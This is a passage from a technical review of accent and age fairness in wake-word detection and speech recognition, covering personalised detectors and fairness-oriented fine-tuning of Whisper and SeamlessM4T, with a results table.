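The setup recording barely changed the accent gap between American and British speakers, which went from 3.14 points to 3.12. Children, the worse-served age group, gained more than speakers overall. The most impressive figure is the 25% reduction in error rate for Indian children, but Labrador and colleagues do not report how many children took part, and a third version of the detector that did worse overall also reduced these children's error rate by 22%.

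Calculating the embedding from the current clip helped every group in the table, and the gap between Indian and British speakers shrank from 2.7 points to 2.0. But this requires running a 22-million-parameter network, about 63 times the size of the detector, on every clip. With the setup recording, the device calculates the embedding once, using a 235,000-parameter network, and the detector grows by only 1%.

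These are equal error rates, so the gaps in misses at a shared threshold could be larger or smaller.

Personalisation creates a new gap if some people skip the setup. Without an embedding, the personalised detector's equal error rate rose from 1.88% to 39.54%, too high for the device to be usable. Labrador and colleagues fixed this by randomly replacing embeddings with a constant during training. The error rate was then 1.85% with an embedding and 2.03% without one, compared with 1.93% for the ordinary detector. People who skipped the setup would therefore be slightly worse off than with the ordinary detector, and this would disadvantage people with unfamiliar accents if they find the setup harder to complete.

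Apple researchers got a larger overall improvement by comparing each new clip with the owner's earlier recordings. In *Improving Voice Trigger Detection with Metric Learning* (Nayak, Higuchi and colleagues, 2022), the detector averages the embeddings of five recordings of the owner saying the wake phrase, then measures how similar the new clip is to that average. Combining this similarity with the ordinary score reduced the share of wake phrases missed from 3.80% to 2.37%, at one false alarm per 100 hours.

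Nayak and colleagues cite accented speakers as a reason for the work, but they give no results by accent or gender. Their 72 test speakers were evenly divided between women and men, so they could have reported at least the gender gap. The second-stage network is much heavier than a typical keyword spotter, so to save power, a small network runs continuously and passes on only likely wake phrases.

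Public datasets make such remedies difficult to test. *Boosting keyword spotting through on-device learnable user speech characteristics* (2024) describes a detector that learns an embedding for its user on the device. The detector was tested on Google Speech Commands, in which only six speakers recorded every class of a ten-word task at least six times, too few to compare accents.

### Fine-tuning for second-language speakers

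Speech recognition offers the most direct test of fairness-oriented training for accents. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, adapted Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T to EdAcc, a collection of 40 hours of English conversation that they divided into 26 accents. They added small trainable layers called adapters to the recognisers and compared ordinary fine-tuning, which minimises the average error, with a combined objective:

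$$L=L_{\text{average}}+0.06\,L_{\text{SD}}+\max_g L_g+0.01\,L_{\text{IRM}}$$

The third term, from group distributionally robust optimisation (Group-DRO), is the loss for the accent $g$ on which the recogniser currently performs worst. Spectral decoupling ($L_{\text{SD}}$) penalises overconfident outputs, and invariant risk minimisation ($L_{\text{IRM}}$) favours patterns that work equally well under different conditions.

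Each cell below gives the average WER across accents, followed by the difference between the worst- and best-served accents in points.

| Recogniser | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 96.0%, gap 124.0 | 48.9%, gap 54.1 | 41.0%, gap 57.8 |
| Whisper base | 65.5%, gap 103.6 | 38.7%, gap 47.9 | 33.7%, gap 59.8 |
| Whisper small | 67.8%, gap 120.5 | 32.9%, gap 39.4 | 30.3%, gap 45.1 |
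| Whisper medium | 61.1%, gap 92.6 | 31.8%, gap 47.6 | 28.2%, gap 35.3 |
| Whisper large | 58.3%, gap 114.0 | 26.7%, gap 30.1 | 24.1%, gap 30.8 |
| SeamlessM4T medium | 67.2%, gap 42.5 | 40.5%, gap 50.8 | 29.0%, gap 29.0 |
| SeamlessM4T large | 65.3%, gap 52.7 | 29.4%, gap 43.3 | 27.1%, gap 37.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. Before fine-tuning, Whisper large had a WER of 114% or more on at least one accent, so much of the benefit may come from stopping the model from outputting long runs of words that weren't spoken, which can be fixed without a fairness method.

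The combined objective lowered average WER further for all seven recognisers, but it widened the gap for four of the five sizes of Whisper compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Swain and colleagues report that it improved Whisper's recognition of every accent. If so, the accents Whisper recognised best improved more than those it recognised worst in those four cases. The gap narrowed for both sizes of SeamlessM4T, although recognition of Urdu-accented and Indian English did not improve.

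With Whisper large, Group-DRO alone did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, although it is designed to help the worst-served accent. The average WER was 33.3% and the gap was 37.6 points, both worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. With SeamlessM4T large, spectral decoupling alone did better than the combined objective, with an average WER of 26.3% and a gap of 28.5 points. The best method seems to depend on the recogniser, or else the differences are partly chance. The 40 hours of speech cover 26 accents, an average of about an hour and a half each for training and testing combined, so a few speakers can determine which accent looks worst.

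*Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning reduced average WER for second-language speakers but increased inequality between proficiency levels.

The adapters add a modest load to a recogniser running on a server. The objective also requires an accent label for every training recording, and few companies have these labels.

### Remedies at different sample rates

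Model selection is the only remedy whose effect we can measure from published results at both 8 kHz and 16 kHz. Hutiri and colleagues also used balanced batches at both rates, but did not compare them with unbalanced ones. They trained and selected separate models for each rate, so the results do not show whether a model chosen for its small gap at 16 kHz would also have a small gap on 8 kHz audio.

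Frequency masking would be the most natural remedy to test next. In 16 kHz audio, the range from 4 to 8 kHz covers about 31 of 128 mel bands. The widest mask that López and colleagues used covered 30 bands, so it could remove almost everything that an 8 kHz recording lacks. Masks rarely fall exactly on that range, but a developer could place some of them there deliberately. That might train a detector to work without the highest frequencies, although it would not restore the information that distinguishes an *s* from an *f*.

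Personalisation could be more sensitive to changes in sample rate. If an owner recorded the wake word through a phone's 16 kHz microphone and later spoke through a headset that transmits at 8 kHz, the new clips would differ from the setup recordings even though the voice is the same. A test would need to pair setup recordings at one rate with wake words at the other, and report missed wake words for each speaker group.
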